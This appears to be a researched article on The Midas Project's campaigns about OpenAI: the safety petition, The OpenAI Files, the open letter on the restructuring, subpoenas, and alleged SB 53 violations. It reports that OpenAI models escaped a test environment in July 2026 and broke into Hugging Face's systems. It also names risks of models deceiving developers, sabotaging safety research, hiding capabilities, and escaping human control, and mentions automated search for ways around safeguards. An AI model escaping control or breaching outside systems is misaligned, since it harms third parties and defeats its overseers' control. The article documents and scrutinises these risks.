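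Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and an archive of those it has completed or changed, which makes part of Watchtower's work easier. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records, for example, that in October Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, ahead of a January 2027 target. The goal was to match or beat what outside participants in its bug bounty programme had found. This goal is easier to check than most of what the frameworks contain because it includes a date and a comparison, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

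In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that companies would discard inconvenient frameworks, a claim that Johnston had called far too strong. Gallagher, writing in his own organisation's newsletter, presents it as a prediction that came true.

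## What did its work on OpenAI consist of, and how did OpenAI respond?

The Midas Project's biggest efforts have been about OpenAI, even though OpenAI did comparatively well in the Seoul Tracker and other companies got an F. These efforts probably began with a petition in May 2024, before the group formally launched.

On 14 May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his colleague Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. They jointly led the "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) wrote that a series of departures had raised doubts about the future of OpenAI's safety team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by late August, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

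The petition *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety* appeared on Change.org on 21 May, the day OpenAI and fifteen other companies made the Seoul commitments. It accused OpenAI of drifting from its nonprofit origins, coming under the control of financial interests and losing the trust of key safety staff. It also accused the company of breaking its safety promises, for instance by reportedly withholding computing power it had promised its safety researchers.

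This is probably the petition Johnston meant when he told donors that The Midas Project had "co-led a petition against OpenAI". The subject matches, and in June he had mentioned work on OpenAI "given recent events". But he named neither the petition nor the group's partners, and the petition doesn't list its organisers. The Change.org page shows 84 signatures. It also directed readers to a separate website with supporting evidence, which may have collected more signatures. If this is the right petition, the group began campaigning against OpenAI three weeks before it began campaigning against Cognition, a much smaller company.

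### What became of the petition's demands

OpenAI met one of the petition's eight demands. It had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The petition's signers wanted OpenAI to release all former staff from these promises, and it released most of them that same week. But the news site Vox had exposed the terms before the petition appeared, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already apologised for part of them, so the petition probably had little to do with the release.

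OpenAI has partly met some other demands. The signers wanted regulators, nonprofits and academics to have early access to its models, and in August 2024 OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test major new models before release. The signers also wanted internal safety teams to be able to veto releases, but OpenAI instead gave a board committee the power to delay them.

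The board itself has changed less. The signers asked for a nonprofit board made up mostly of leaders in AI safety and civil society. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the eleven members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the board of the for-profit business. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required it to add a director of this kind.

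The signers wanted a "more binding" version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. California's legislature did more to bring that about than OpenAI did, because SB 53 now requires the company to follow its published policy.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI met the demand to stop lobbying for weaker regulation. In August 2024, it publicly opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". However, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI opposed. The hack took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen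 the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The break-in is a much more likely reason for that request than a petition from two years earlier.

### The OpenAI Files

The complaint about OpenAI's nonprofit origins became the main one in 2025 because OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' profits and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit.

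OpenAI first planned to make its for-profit subsidiary independent of the nonprofit that controlled it. In May 2025 it dropped that plan and proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would stay in control.

On 18 June, The Midas Project published The OpenAI Files, a report of about 50 pages, with The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for tougher rules on large technology companies. According to The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the report drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. It covered the exit agreements, broken safety promises, product launches put ahead of careful development, and board members'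 potential conflicts of interest. The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight.

Much of the report is about Altman. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, partly because of how he communicated with its members, and he returned within about a week. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had reportedly told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

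Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, wrote that the press had already reported much of the information over the years. The OpenAI Files were mainly useful for putting it all in one place, which would help an official or journalist who needed to understand the restructuring quickly, but collecting claims doesn't make any of them better supported. Some of the critics were also not neutral witnesses, because they had gone to a competitor. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who reportedly described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting", co-founded Anthropic, and Leike later joined them there. They may still be right, and concerns about OpenAI may be why they left.

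Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project, said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Johnston focused instead on OpenAI's legal structure, arguing that its nonprofit status gave it a legal obligation to every reader of the report. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Seven questions about the restructuring

The Midas Project next organised an open letter, published on 4 August 2025, asking OpenAI to explain its plans. It worked with EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit groups, and with the people who had led the writing of an earlier open letter, Not For Private Gain. In that letter, published in April, former OpenAI employees and others had asked state attorneys general to stop the restructuring.

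According to Encode (2025), a youth-led AI policy group whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was one of those lead authors, the August letter contained questions on seven subjects:

- whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first;
- whether the nonprofit would lose its power over the business;
- whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest;
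- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits;
- whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI;
- whether it would keep to its charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first;
- what was in the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary.

More than 100 people and organisations signed the letter at the start, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former OpenAI team members. The Midas Project says on its website that more than 10,000 eventually signed, and Field gives the same figure. In the letter, as quoted in Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*, the signers told OpenAI that "the stakes could not be higher". In milder terms, Johnston said the organisers were trying to take OpenAI's leaders at their word about benefiting humanity, and that it was time for those leaders to "show the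 receipts".

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the letter point by point, but some of the answers came with the restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved it on 28 October, according to Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). The nonprofit kept formal control of the business, but OpenAI removed the profit caps that the campaigners had wanted to keep and gave investors ordinary shares instead.

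### The subpoena

On the evening of 19 August 2025, fifteen days after the letter came out, a man arrived at Johnston's home with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. Johnston was travelling in California and found out from his roommate, according to Field. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can subpoena an outsider who may hold relevant evidence. This subpoena was part of the lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

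In an interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to and what it had told them. It also asked about congressional offices and potential investors. The Decoder reports that the demand also covered all communications with journalists. Johnston found it "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and had sent someone there. He wrote in October that he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund his group if it had asked only that.

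The Midas Project was one of at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, according to NBC News. Encode and Calvin each received a subpoena. In October, Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation in a post that spread widely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that this did not seem great.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as part of preserving evidence for the Musk case. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early on and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and links to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that having a sheriff deliver the papers was standard procedure. According to Krietzberg's (2025) summary in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, Kwon's position was that this was routine fact-finding.

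OpenAI had some reason to look for connections between Musk and the nonprofits, including whether he was paying for a public campaign against it. Musk was a rival facing OpenAI in court, he and the nonprofits were both trying to stop or change the same restructuring, and some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Fortune reported that several signers of Not For Private Gain had also joined a group of former employees who asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

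The suspicion seems doubtful, though, because three months before the subpoena The Midas Project had drawn attention to the missed deadline at Musk's own xAI, an odd thing for a Musk-funded campaign to do. The breadth of the request is also hard to explain. OpenAI could have asked only for the group's financial records and its correspondence with Musk or his companies. The group's conversations with journalists and congressional offices would reveal much more about the campaign than about who was behind it. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with one employee has to spend far more time and money answering such a demand than the company spends sending it. Former OpenAI employees may also hesitate to talk to a group that might have to hand over their messages.

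It isn't publicly clear how the matter ended, or whether The Midas Project handed anything over.

### The first allegation under SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

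The Midas Project made its first allegation within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

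OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The model had not shown this ability in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

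The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary.

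Calvin, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler all thought the wording was clear. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Calvin and Adler had both been involved in the campaign against the restructuring. The Midas Project has a better argument in how OpenAI handled uncertainty. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the rating anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it assumed that the model was below the threshold. A cautious company would have assumed that the model reached the threshold in both cases, which by OpenAI's own reading would have triggered the safeguards.

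Johnston returned to the dispute in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. He told Nolan that the model behind it clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". The break-in involved newer models than GPT-5.3-Codex. It makes the same defence much harder to use for those models, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have worked alone for days. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models' risk level under its framework, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

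Gallagher uses the February dispute to argue that SB 53 is too weak, because no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a release and a $1 million penalty means little to a company worth $730 billion. She also discusses the policy writer Dean Ball's defence of the law. He thinks its flexibility may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the standards, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

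### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second set of allegations depends less on how a sentence is interpreted. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The framework committed OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

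OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these releases contain no risk tiers in any category. In September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, and emphasized the missing assessments of loss of control.

OpenAI said again that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

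That answer works reasonably well for cyberattacks, where anyone can see what OpenAI found even without a tier. It doesn't work for loss of control because, according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have assessed it privately, but that would not settle the matter, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks when they release a new model. On the published record, this complaint is the stronger of the two, and OpenAI could answer much of it by publishing the tiers.

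Neither complaint appears to have led to public enforcement action. When Fortune asked about the first one in February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.
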